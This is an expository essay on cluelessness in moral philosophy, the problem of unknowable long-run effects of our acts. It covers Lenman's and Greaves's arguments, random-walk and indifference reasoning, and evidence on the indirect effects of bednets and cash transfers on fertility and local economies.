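# Cluelessness about the long-run effects of our actions

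## The problem and the concepts it needs

Cluelessness, in moral philosophy, is ignorance about whether an act does more good than harm, counting all its effects. Those effects continue for as long as there is anyone left to affect. The person acting can foresee a few of them, mostly the immediate ones, and the rest may add up to far more. *Consequentialism* (2020), an encyclopedia entry, uses the case of a stranger who pulls an infant out of a pond to show that good intentions do not always lead to good results. The rescue is plainly good for the infant, but the stranger cannot find out whether the world will go better over the next thousand years because this child grew up, had children and changed the lives of everyone she met. The same holds for voting, giving to charity, or crossing the road now rather than a minute later. If the unforeseen effects are larger than the foreseen ones,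 they may decide whether an act does more good than harm, and then it seems that nobody ever knows whether it does.

G. E. Moore (1903) wrote in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, that anyone who chooses an act by its near effects makes a "large postulate" that its more distant effects will not generally reverse the balance of good. He sketched a defence of the postulate but admitted that it was not a proof. The present debate starts with *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), in which James Lenman argued that our ignorance of distant effects leaves consequentialists with no basis for ethical guidance. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves replied that Lenman's cases are harmless, but that cases of what she called complex cluelessness are not. In these cases, we have specific reasons to expect an act's long-run effects to be good, other specific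 reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two.

The latest debate concerns unawareness, the failure to conceive of some possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (June 2025) argues that unawareness defeats the usual way of comparing acts. His *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (October 2025) discusses bracketing, which in its basic form means basing a choice only on those beneficiaries for whom the comparison of the acts is determinate. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 2026) that invited criticism of DiGiovanni's argument and included an essay competition on it.

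### Credence, expected value and sign

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads is as confident of heads as of tails. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor has credence 0.7 that a new health programme will do 10 units of good and credence 0.3 that it will backfire and do 5 units of harm. The programme's expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. Neither outcome is worth 5.5 units, but the figure combines the likely gain and the less likely loss into one number that the donor can compare with the expected value of other uses of the money. The orthodox rule for decisions under uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected value, though some philosophers would give extra weight to avoiding the bad outcomes.

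The sign of an act is whether its total effect is good or bad compared with an alternative. In *Normative Ethics*, Shelly Kagan (1998) points out that moral philosophers use words like "results" more broadly than other people do. They mean everything that ultimately happens if one acts, including what would have happened anyway, and they count late or indirect results as much as immediate ones. When one compares two acts by subtracting the value of one future from the value of the other, whatever the futures have in common cancels out.

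Fred Feldman argued that people are even worse placed to judge expected value than to judge actual outcomes, since they would have to estimate the expected value of each act, including all its consequences. Greaves replies that they need to estimate only the difference in expected value between the two acts, which is far less demanding. People may still be unable to estimate that difference.

An indirect effect is an effect beyond the one an intervention aims at. Charity evaluators also call it a "flow-through effect". A programme that hands out bednets aims to prevent malaria, so any change it makes to the size of the population is an indirect effect. Indirect effects can be near in time, and they can be foreseeable. For the purposes of expected value, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable whenever one has clear overall reason to think it more likely on one course of action than on another,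 even if it is very unlikely on both. For example, most buildings never burn down, but an architect knows that a fire door lowers the chance of someone dying in a fire.

### Objectively and subjectively better

One act is objectively better than another if it would in fact have better consequences. It is subjectively better if its expected value is higher given the agent's credences when she chooses.

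The two can differ in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and she cannot tell which is which. Suppose a full cure is worth +100, death −100 and partial relief +90. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. So Jill should prescribe A, although she is certain that A is not the objectively best choice. The case also shows that we should not always do whatever is most likely to be objectively best, since A has no chance of being that.

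Some philosophers replace the agent's actual credences with the probabilities that her evidence supports, which can differ if she believes things against her evidence. Greaves thinks this makes little difference to the basic problem. The objective notion makes sense only if there is a fact about how history would have gone had one acted otherwise, and Greaves assumes determinism to secure such a fact. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Alan Hájek finds the assumption of such facts startling and considers it a far worse problem for objective consequentialism than cluelessness.

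Jill at least knows what the possible outcomes are and how much is at stake. Alastair Norcross's *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future* (1990) describes a case in which unseen effects can outweigh the one the agent sees. A dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. The fate of a second prisoner, Jones, depends on her decision and on a coin toss whose result she will never learn. If the coin lands heads, Jones shares Smith's fate; if it lands tails, he gets the opposite. The expected number of survivors is 1.5 if the visitor chooses life for Smith and 0.5 if she chooses death. Adding a third prisoner, Wilson, with his own coin toss raises these figures to 2 and 1, but choosing life for Smith can now turn out worse. If both coins land tails, which happens one time in four, choosing life for Smith leaves one survivor, while choosing death would have left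 two.

Norcross then raises the number of other prisoners to seven million and claims that the choice is just as clear. The arithmetic supports this. With seven million independent tosses, the chance that life for Smith leads to the better outcome is only about 50.015 per cent. The two choices will differ on average by about two thousand lives, in a direction the visitor cannot know. But sparing Smith still has an expected value exactly one life higher, because every other prisoner is as likely to gain from that choice as to lose by it. The visitor therefore knows which choice is subjectively better, despite being nearly clueless about which is objectively better.

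The argument depends on the coins being fair. If each coin favoured tails by more than one part in fourteen million, condemning Smith would have the higher expected value. Norcross concedes that his example does not exactly model our position regarding the future, since real credences are not all one or one half, but he thinks a more complicated version would make the same point. That claim is much less obvious than the rest of his argument, because a visitor who had specific reasons to suspect a bias in the coins, some pointing towards heads and others towards tails, could no longer decide by considering Smith's fate alone.

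### Which moral theories face the worry

Consequentialism is the view that the moral status of an act depends only on its consequences. An impartial altruist gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live. The two often go together, but someone who thinks she must keep her promises whatever the results can still give the welfare of people in the year 3000 as much weight as that of people today when she donates.

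The worry is most serious for consequentialists, because they judge acts only by their consequences. Tyler Cowen (2006) begins *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* with a common statement of the objection, which is that an act favoured by all the evidence may still have horrible results centuries later, and if it does, it was wrong. Since an act's effects never stop, no one can ever be sure that it was right.

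Many philosophers have written as though this were a problem only for consequentialists. Greaves's examples include Lenman, Norcross, Feldman, Cowen, Dale Dorsey (*Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, 2012) and Joanna Burch-Brown (*Clues for Consequentialists*, 2014). Several of them defend consequentialism, but even they treat it as the view that the problem threatens. Dorsey holds that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in an external world, and Burch-Brown thinks, for statistical reasons, that the argument is too pessimistic.

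The framing is hard to defend. J. J. C. Smart (1973) explained why in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, using W. D. Ross as his example of an opponent. Ross held that we have several basic duties, including keeping promises and beneficence (doing good to others), any of which can give way to a weightier one. If no one can tell which acts do good, no one can tell what beneficence requires, so Smart concluded that Ross's system would be "fatally affected" too. "Fatally" is a little strong, since a follower of Ross still knows to keep a promise when nothing else is at stake. But if every act has vast unseen effects, something else is always at stake. Since a large enough good can justify breaking a promise, someone who can't tell how much good or harm would result can't tell whether to keep the promise either.

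Greaves, who counts Kagan and Smart as allies here, argues that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to the goodness of consequences. The problem also arises outside morality. A parent who cares only about her own family has to choose a job or a town to live in, and the choice will affect her children and grandchildren in ways she cannot trace. Elinor Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, takes this furthest. She argues that we have no independent defence for assuming that unforeseeable effects cancel out, but that giving up this assumption would mean giving up practical rationality as a whole.

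So the worry is general, but it affects some moral theories more than others. A theory escapes it entirely only if it gives consequences no weight or restricts which of them count, for example to those the agent intends. For other theories, the damage depends on how much of their guidance comes from total consequences. In a later summary of his argument, DiGiovanni similarly limits it to impartial altruism and says it does not follow that nothing we do matters.

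### Small, unpredictable, or of unknown sign

Discussions of cluelessness often conflate the claims that later effects are small, that they are unpredictable, and that their sign is unknown. Each can be true without the others, and they have very different implications for the argument.

If the later effects of our acts were small, our ignorance of them would not matter. Moore hoped they were small. He reasoned that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act one chose. The act leaves only "trifling modifications" spread over a wide area, whereas most things of great importance are concentrated and prominent. Smart, who compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, found the idea plausible but said he did not know how to prove it. Norcross sees no good reason to believe it, and Greaves rejects it because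 even trivial acts help determine which children people conceive, and so what those children go on to do.

Unpredictability is a weaker objection than people tend to assume. Smart gave the example of Adam and Eve deciding whether to have a child, with an endless line of descendants depending on their choice. The remote effects are enormous, and no one could predict them in detail. But if there is reason to think that each generation will be more happy than not, the couple know that the overall effect is positive, which is all they need to know. For ordinary parents, Smart argued that ecological limits will keep the future population roughly the same size whether or not they have descendants, and that there is no reason to suppose their descendants would be happier or less happy than other people. This argument doesn't rely on effects dying away like ripples. The descendants' lives matter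 as much as before, but Smart leaves them out because he has no more reason to count them in favor of having a child than against it.

That leaves unknown sign, which does threaten to leave an agent unable to decide if the effects are also large. The unknown sign may be that of the actual difference between two acts' results or that of the expected difference. In Norcross's prison, the sign of the actual difference is all but unknown, but the sign of the expected difference is known. Moore missed this distinction. He asked how anyone could establish "even a probability" that one act will have a better total result than another, and concluded that, without some proof that far effects are minor, no one has a rational ground for calling one act even probably right and another wrong. The visitor to the prison can hardly say that sparing Smith will probably turn out better when the probability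 is 50.015 per cent, but she still has a good reason to spare him. Whether the rest of us are in her position depends on what credences we ought to have about effects we know almost nothing about.

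## Random ripple effects and the principle of indifference

Most of the effects we know nothing about come from changes in who is born. Greaves gives the example of someone who stops on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of that day, both of them reach places at slightly different times. They delay or hurry other people by a few seconds, which in turn changes whom others happen to meet. Some of the people affected were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is an effect of stopping to help.

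Philosophers call an act identity-affecting if it changes who comes to exist, and almost any act can be identity-affecting. In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen points out that a driver who stops at a traffic light instead of going through on yellow changes the length of other people's commutes, which changes the timing of millions of later conceptions. The people born as a result marry differently, and the next generation is made up of entirely different people.

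### Lenman's argument

Lenman turned this mechanism into an argument against consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) reconstruct it in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Acts that affect who is born, and acts that lead to such acts, normally have enormous further effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts, such as killing someone or having a child, plainly affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts lead to acts that do.
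3. So the foreseeable consequences of all these acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences.
4. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust affected who was born on a huge scale, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether he acted wrongly.
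7. But we can tell that he acted wrongly.
8. So consequentialism is false.

The second complaint in the notes is that nobody could use consequentialism to decide what to do. This matters more to anyone who has to choose. A consequentialist could answer the first complaint by accepting that we don't know what is right, but that answer would not help a donor choose.

Cowen argues that our acts can change history by affecting who is born, even if most people make no difference to history and most small changes have no lasting effect. It is enough that a few people matter as much as Hitler or Lenin did, since any act will sooner or later affect whether someone like that is born. Tolstoy thought that even Napoleon made no difference, but Cowen finds this implausible.

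Another reply narrows what counts as a consequence. In ordinary speech we often treat a causal chain as broken once another person freely intervenes, so if you saved someone's life, her great-grandchild's crimes would not be consequences of your act. The notes express doubt that this reply fits the spirit of consequentialism, since the reasons for giving to famine relief do not seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine.

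In a 2026 article in *The Journal of Ethics*, Joe Slater points to "closed scenarios", cases described so that an act cannot have far-reaching effects. A choice made in the last minute before all life ends might be an example. If such cases are possible, consequentialists can sometimes tell right from wrong. But no real donor or voter is in a closed scenario, and Slater does not expect many readers to find the response satisfying.

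The fourth step, which concerns actual consequences, is the most open to attack. A consequentialist can say that the right act, or at least the one to choose, is the one with the highest expected value. According to the notes, Lenman replies that the only justification for choosing this way would be that it actually produces the best results, which we are in no position to know. But there may be independent reasons to judge acts by their expected value. Jackson's example of a physician with three drugs suggests one, since she should choose a drug she knows is not the best. Whether the appeal to expected value succeeds then depends on how the ripple effects change expected value.

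### Why later effects neither fade nor cancel out

As Greaves notes, the number of people whose identities an act affects is likely to grow with each generation, and what one child does in a lifetime usually matters more than whether someone crosses a road safely once. So later effects probably don't fade in the way Moore and Smart hoped. If they did, or if they cancelled out, the theory would not need to change.

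The other hope is that the effects are large but the good ones cancel the bad ones. Greaves rejects this too, using the theory of random walks. Suppose that an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The expected total of the unforeseeable effects is zero, but the average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is about √(2n/π) for n effects, which is about 80 here.

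The foreseeable benefit has to be compared with the total of the random effects, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of effects. People understandably expect cancellation because good and bad effects do balance in proportion, since a total of 80 is less than one per cent of 10,000.

The same model gives the probability that the act is objectively better. The sum of 10,000 effects of +1 or −1 is always even, so after adding the foreseeable benefit of 1, the act is better whenever the sum is zero or more. The sum is zero about 0.8 per cent of the time and positive in half of the remaining cases, or 49.6 per cent of the time. The act is therefore better with a probability of 50.4 per cent. Its expected advantage is 1, the same as if it had no unforeseeable effects, because the expected sum of those effects is zero.

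| Unforeseeable effects | Average size of their total | Chance that the act is objectively better | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 54% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 50.4% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 50.04% | 1 |

Elgin, in *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015), uses a similar model against Kagan's claim that unforeseen good and bad effects roughly balance and that we can largely disregard them. He compares two acts, one foreseeably better than the other by 10 units. If each act also has 1,000 unforeseen effects, the other act has a more than 40 per cent chance of having the better consequences, and this chance approaches 50 per cent as the number of effects rises. Elgin concludes that acting on foreseeable consequences is barely more reliable than acting at random.

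This is right if reliability means how often one picks the objectively better act. But it doesn't follow that one might as well choose at random. In Elgin's model, someone who chooses at random ends up 5 units worse off on average than someone who always takes the foreseeably better act.

Real effects vary in size, and many share a cause, such as a single dictator. Both features tend to make the total larger, which brings the chance of being right even closer to one half. Greaves accepts this result and concedes to Lenman that we can never be justified in having a credence much above 50 per cent that one act is objectively better than another.

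### Why they drop out of expected value

By assumption, each effect in the model is as likely to be good as bad. Greaves argues for something similar about real acts by pairing each possible story about their effects with one in which those effects are reversed.

A murderous dictator might come to power in the 22nd century and do an amount of harm v. He affects the comparison between helping the old lady and not helping her only if that choice determines whether he comes to power. Let p be one's credence that helping her would bring him to power, and q one's credence that helping her would keep him out of power. His contribution to the expected value of helping, compared with not helping, is then p × (−v) + q × v = (q − p)v.

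According to Greaves, for any story in which helping an old lady leads to a dictator, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping her does, so we should have equal credence in the two. The possibility of a dictator then adds nothing to the difference in expected value between the acts, however bad that outcome would be. The same holds for every other effect of this kind, so the difference depends only on the acts' foreseeable effects. Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for ignorance about effects that could follow equally well, and in matching ways, from either of two acts. She considers it harmless.

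Lenman tries to make this seem absurd with an example that Cowen retells. The Allies have to choose one of two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One is probably much better than the other, but they have no military reason to favour either. If they land at beach A, a dog will break its leg. By Greaves's reasoning, they should land at beach B for the sake of the dog. Lenman thinks the dog gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose beach B, given how much else is at stake.

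Cowen suspects that the example relies on what he calls the Principle of Roughness. Two options can be roughly equal in value and remain so after a small improvement to one of them. Someone who can't say whether Beethoven or Mozart was the better composer need not choose Beethoven just because a lovely two-minute piano piece of his is discovered. Similarly, if the beaches are only roughly equal, the dog may not make one of them the better choice.

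So it matters whether the contribution of the unknown effects is exactly zero or only roughly zero. In Lenman's example as he describes it, the Allies have no reason apart from the dog to favor either beach, so the contribution should be exactly zero and they should spare the dog. This does not seem absurd on reflection. As the MIT notes say, a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, and the same goes for a dog's leg. The example may be persuasive because real commanders would know a great deal about both beaches. Their reasons for each would be hard to compare, so the beaches would be only roughly equal.

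### The principle of indifference

Lenman objects that the pairing argument assumes a principle of indifference. This principle applies to mutually exclusive propositions that are evidentially symmetric, meaning that one has no more reason to believe any one of them than another. It requires equal credence in each, given that one of them is true. Greaves agrees that she needs some version of this principle. Without it, she could not criticise someone who is 90 per cent confident that helping old ladies leads to dictators more often than not helping them does, despite having no reason to think so.

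In its general form, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose that all one knows about a book is that its cover has a single colour. One has no evidence about whether the cover is red, so the principle seems to require a credence of 1/2 that it is. But if there are eight possible colours, one also has no evidence about which of them the cover has, so the principle seems to require a credence of 1/8 that it is red. The answer depends on the partition, the way one divides up the possibilities.

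Restricting the principle to natural partitions does not solve the problem, because it can be unclear which partitions are natural. The list of colours may look more natural than "red or not red", but Greaves points out that nothing settles whether turquoise belongs on the list as a separate colour. The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Suppose we know only that a car took between one and two minutes to drive a mile, so its average speed was between 30 and 60 miles per hour. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible speeds, the chance that it averaged more than 45 miles per hour is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the possible times, the chance is 1/3. Neither speed nor time is a more natural measure than the other.

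Greaves reports a widespread consensus among philosophers that problems like these are fatal to the principle. Many of its critics think that only information about frequencies or mechanisms can tell us what credences to have. She replies that the contradictions refute only the unrestricted principle, and that nearly every true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. If we know only that someone is about to flip a coin, any credence in heads other than 1/2 seems unacceptably arbitrary. She also argues that we rely on indifference whenever we trust medical trials, because statisticians need a prior (a credence held before seeing the data) to draw conclusions from the data, and they usually choose one that favours no hypothesis.

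The coin is the better of her examples. The medical example shows that we need some prior, but not that the principle of indifference determines which one. A prior that is flat on one scale may not be flat on another, as with the car. Enough data will also bring people with quite different priors to nearly the same conclusion, but nobody will ever have data on an act's effects over the next thousand years.

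Greaves admits that she cannot say exactly which restricted principle is true, and relies on the intuition that mirror-image stories are one of the cases where indifference works. There is also reason to think that these stories escape the problem of partitions. That problem arises for "red" and "not red" because one can divide "not red" into many colours without dividing "red". The dictator stories match in every detail, so if one divides the story in which helping leads to a dictator into ten more specific ones, its mirror image divides into ten in the same way. The two therefore stay equally probable on any partition that treats them alike.

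What we know about conception also gives the pairing some support that critics of the principle can accept. Hájek compares conceptions to lotteries. He imagines that entering a pub at one particular millisecond would lead to a future full of Buddhas and Einsteins, and entering a millisecond later to one full of Hitlers and Stalins. Even if God told someone this, they couldn't use it, because nobody can control their arrival that finely. Hájek's target is objective consequentialism, but the point also helps Greaves. Helping the old lady and walking past can each be done through a large range of precise movements, which lead to wildly different futures. Choosing between them is a bit like choosing which hand to toss a coin with, which may change the result but hardly affects the chance of heads.

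This shows only that the chances are close. A tiny difference in the chance of a huge disaster could still outweigh the benefit of a safe crossing, so Greaves needs the principle of indifference after all, to rule out any reason to think that the remaining difference favours one act over the other.

Mason thinks that practical rationality cannot do without the principle. She compares it to inductive reasoning, which P. F. Strawson thought needs no outside justification because it is part of what being rational means. In her version of the principle, we should treat unforeseeable consequences as cancelling each other out. As the random walk shows, that would be false as a description of what will happen, but it is reasonable as a rule for calculating expected value. The comparison with induction explains why it would be odd to give up indifference altogether, but not where indifference applies,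 which the problem of partitions leaves open.

### Repeated acts and large benefits

Some replies to Lenman try to do without the principle. Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we have good reason to adopt strategies based on them. The random walk shows how this could work. Suppose a person performs 10,000 acts, each with a foreseeable benefit of 1 and 10,000 random effects of its own. The benefits add up to 10,000, while the random effects have a standard deviation of 100 × √10,000 = 10,000. The strategy as a whole has about an 84 per cent chance of doing more good than harm, compared with 50.4 per cent for a single act. With 40,000 acts, the chance is about 98 per cent.

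The calculation assumes that the random effects of different acts have no overall tendency to be bad and that they are independent, even though all the acts belong to one history and affect the same future people. Burch-Brown acknowledges that the law of large numbers, on which she relies, applies only to events that we can sensibly treat as having an underlying probability distribution, as we can with dice and the climate. She also acknowledges that philosophers disagree about which events those are. We have statistics on the effects of vaccination over decades but not over millennia. Her argument does not really avoid the need for indifference, because something has to justify the assumption that the effects beyond our records show no pattern of their own.

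Cowen replies that some benefits are large enough to act on despite the uncertainty. In his example, a suicide bomber is trying to set off a nuclear device in Manhattan. No reasonable person would argue against stopping the bomber, even though doing so will change who is born and one of those people may be another Hitler. In the model with 10,000 random effects, a benefit of 200 makes an act objectively better with a probability of about 98 per cent. If the unknown effects cancel only roughly, a large benefit can still settle a choice that sparing a dog a broken leg would not.

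Burch-Brown worries that larger acts will tend to have larger hidden effects, in which case their foreseeable effects are no more likely to outweigh the hidden ones. This is less of a problem for effects on who is born. If stopping at a traffic light eventually leads to an entirely different population, stopping a bomber can't change more than that. But large acts also have particular effects on politics and the economy, and her worry seems justified for those.

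Cowen thinks the long-run effects of stopping the bomber are probably good as well, because an explosion could lead to more attacks and even to a general collapse. This is plausible, but it assumes we have some reason to expect good long-run effects, which Lenman says we never have. Cowen's other argument does not depend on this assumption. There is some chance that an asteroid or another disaster will soon end history, in which case only the short run matters. He says that if everything else is impossible to estimate, that possibility should decide the choice. This would follow if the long run contributed nothing to expected value. But if its contribution is unknown rather than zero, adding a small known amount does not tell us the sign of the total.

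### When simple cases turn complex

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. On her view, Greaves's example of a simple case, helping an old lady, is not simple. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her, to encourage them to help others. They may grow up more charitable and give money to the causes that Greaves considers complex.

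This story seems more plausible than its opposite, in which being ignored at the roadside inspires someone's grandchildren to be kind. But it is unclear whether the effect would be good, because more donations might mean a larger population, with further effects of its own. So even here there are specific reasons on both sides, and it is hard to say how they compare.

Other critics have looked for asymmetries in cases chosen to be as symmetrical as possible. Word of a good deed may spread further if you help an old lady on Tuesday rather than Monday, because people may use social media more on Tuesdays. In a choice between two chairs, one may be closer or more likely to have splinters. These critics conclude that simple and complex cases differ only in degree.

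Probably hardly any real choice is perfectly symmetrical, but it doesn't follow that the pairing argument fails, because one act can have both symmetrical and asymmetrical effects. Helping the old lady changes which children are conceived, and it may also make her grandchildren kinder. The effects of changing who is conceived are still matched by equally likely opposite effects, so they contribute nothing to expected value, and Lenman based his argument on these effects. Simple cluelessness is better understood as ignorance about a kind of effect than as a feature of certain choices.

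That leaves the effects we have some specific reason to expect. Some critics who regard the distinction as one of degree add that stories about grandchildren or social media are too unlikely to be worth thinking about. This is sensible practical advice, because nobody could weigh every such story before acting. But an unlikely effect can still matter. If helping someone changes the chance of an outcome worth ten billion units by one in a billion, that change is worth 10 units in expectation, ten times the benefit of the act in the random walk. We can ignore such possibilities only if their expected value is small or if the good and bad ones cancel out. Assuming this does little harm when we cross a road, but it is much harder to assume when we make a large donation meant to do as much good as possible.

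## Conflicting reasons and the indirect effects of charity

Someone deciding whether to give a large sum to charity is in what Greaves calls complex cluelessness if three conditions hold:

1. She has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of giving would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of keeping the money.
2. She also has some reasons to think that they would systematically tend to be substantially worse.
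3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Greaves states the conditions for any pair of acts, and admits that talk of reasons and systematic tendencies is less precise than she would like. But the word "systematically" excludes cases like the one where helping an old lady leads to a dictator, because helping old ladies doesn't tend to bring dictators to power. Saving children's lives does tend to affect population size, and there are serious arguments for and against a larger population.

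Greaves argues that having inconclusive reasons on both sides does not justify giving each side a credence of one half, as it does in the dictator stories, because the two sides here look symmetrical only when described very abstractly. The case for thinking that the world is overpopulated might rest on farmland and pollution, while the case for thinking that it is underpopulated might rest on inventions or the value of additional happy lives. These cases are not mirror images, and dividing one into more specific versions does not divide the other in the same way, so the defence of indifference that works for the dictator stories fails here. And, as Greaves says, no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

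Long-run effects that a donor considers equally likely to be good or bad can still have a nonzero expected value. If the donor values them at 10 units if good and −12 if bad, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1.

Small differences in credence can also change whether a donation's expected value is positive or negative. Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 1 and long-run effects of either +10 or −10, and let p be the donor's credence that the long-run effects are good. The expected value of donating is 1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9, which is positive only if p is above 0.45. If the long-run effects are ten times larger, p has to be above 0.495. A donor who can't say whether p should be 0.4 or 0.6 therefore can't tell whether donating does more good than harm in expectation, even if she is sure of the direct benefit.

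### Lives saved and children born

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out free insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, it consistently topped charity evaluators' rankings. The standard calculation counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent, and valued what each child gains by living perhaps another 60 years.

This is the part of the case with the best evidence. GiveWell, which recommends charities by their estimated cost-effectiveness, bases its estimate of the effect of nets on a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. A critic objected that GiveWell had credited a programme of preventive malaria drugs with avoiding half an indirect death for every malaria death avoided, but had forgotten to do the same for nets. GiveWell replied that for the drugs it estimates the fall in malaria cases, then the fall in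 malaria deaths, and then allows for indirect deaths, whereas for nets it starts from the pooled result. The reply succeeds if the pooled studies counted deaths from every cause, because the total then already includes indirect deaths. Such studies can detect an indirect effect even if nobody knows how it comes about.

Saving a child's life plainly benefits the child. The effects on everyone else may be much larger in total, and Greaves thinks we do not know whether they are good or bad overall. The most obvious of these effects involve population size. Saving a child adds one person at first, that person may later have children, and lower child mortality may change how many children other parents have.

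*The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (Roodman, 2014), written at GiveWell's request, reviews the evidence on how falling mortality affects births. The raw figures suggest that saving lives shrinks the population. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, while deaths of children under 15 fell from 1.8 to 0.2 per woman. That is about two fewer births for every death avoided. Comparing countries in 1990 gives about four.

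Roodman doubted that these ratios showed only the effect of deaths on births. A family seems unlikely to have four extra children because it lost one. More plausibly, some of the causation runs the other way, since a woman who has fewer children has fewer who can die. Schooling for women and rising incomes could also reduce both births and deaths. Roodman therefore looked at historical records, comparisons between countries, changes within countries over time, natural experiments and large household surveys, though he called the evidence "fragmentary and suspect".

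Mortality can affect births through parents' decisions or through biology. A couple who want two children will often have another if one dies, so saving that child prevents a later birth. Biology matters more where couples do not limit births. A mother who loses a baby stops breastfeeding and can conceive again sooner, so saving the baby delays her next pregnancy. But preventing malaria can also add births, because a woman without it is more likely to carry a pregnancy to a live birth.

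Roodman concluded that where families are approaching two children or fewer, each life saved prevents nearly one birth, so the population hardly changes. In places like Niger and Mali, he thought it more plausible that each life saved prevents a half or a third of a birth, so saving 100 children would add about 50 to 67 people in the short term. He expected even these countries to move to smaller families eventually.

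Newer evidence comes from a large experiment in Kenya, although it involved cash, not bednets. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, in villages that researchers chose at random from a group of 653. Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, later collected records of over 100,000 births in the area. Among recipient households with a pregnancy during the payment period, infant deaths fell by 48 per cent, or about 19 per thousand births. The share of women giving birth temporarily rose by 10 per cent, but the number of children they had over their lifetimes did not change.

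The experiment provides good evidence that cash near the time of birth saves infants, though the paper has not yet passed peer review. It provides much weaker evidence about how saving an infant affects later births, so it counts little against Roodman's view that parents have fewer children when more survive. Even if every life saved had prevented a later birth, there would have been only about 19 fewer births for every thousand in the affected group, a change that would be hard to detect beside a temporary rise of 10 per cent. The money itself may also have affected couples' plans.

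Bednets probably increase the population where families are large and leave it about the same where they are small. *Five ways to handle flow-through effects*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises the possibility that bednets reduce the population, but Roodman found that births rarely fall by more than deaths do.

It is harder to say whether a larger population would be good. GiveWell pointed out that faster population growth need not mean overpopulation or lower living standards. Greaves nonetheless thinks we cannot entirely dismiss the hypothesis that the harm from additional people exceeds the benefit to the children saved, though we cannot be confident that it is true either. Someone who refuses to donate because she is convinced there are already too many people does not face this uncertainty, since she thinks she knows that the overall effect of donating is bad.

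### Local economies and long-run growth

Indirect effects on incomes are easier to measure, at least over a few years. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examines how the Kenyan experiment affected people who received no money. The researchers divided the area into groups of villages and randomly chose whether two-thirds or one-third of the villages in each group would get payments. Within the chosen villages, only households with thatched roofs qualified, about a third of the total. The payments equalled about 75 per cent of a recipient household's annual spending.

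Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have, a gain roughly as large as recipients'. Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, so the extra spending bought more goods. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar of aid raised local economic activity by about $2.50. They tentatively suggested that businesses had spare capacity. The average non-farm business saw only 1.9 customers an hour, so its owner could serve more people without hiring anyone.

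The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the neighbours benefited. Two separate calculations, one from spending and the other from income, also gave similar totals. Some caution about the size of the effect is reasonable, because the researchers had only partial data for the months just after the payments, and one of them, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board. They also found a slight rise in asset inequality within villages, which could matter if people care about their relative standing.

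None of this transfers directly to bednets, which do not bring $1,000 into each household. Nets could raise incomes if healthier children learn more and later earn more, or if adults lose fewer working days to malaria, but we would need separate evidence to estimate the size of that effect. Even if we knew that bednets made the next generation richer, we would still need to know what greater wealth does in the long run. *Five ways to handle flow-through effects* raises the question of whether economic development makes a technological catastrophe more likely. Wealth might also pay for measures to prevent one.

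The Kenyan experiment also helps explain why researchers can measure some indirect effects and not others. Many experiments assign programmes to whole villages and assume that the effects stop at the village boundary. Egger and colleagues found that business gains depended largely on how much cash had reached the surrounding area, and that the average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages. A researcher who ignored these spillovers would have compared villages that received cash with villages that the cash had already helped. Randomising larger areas solved this problem by ensuring that some areas received much less money than others.

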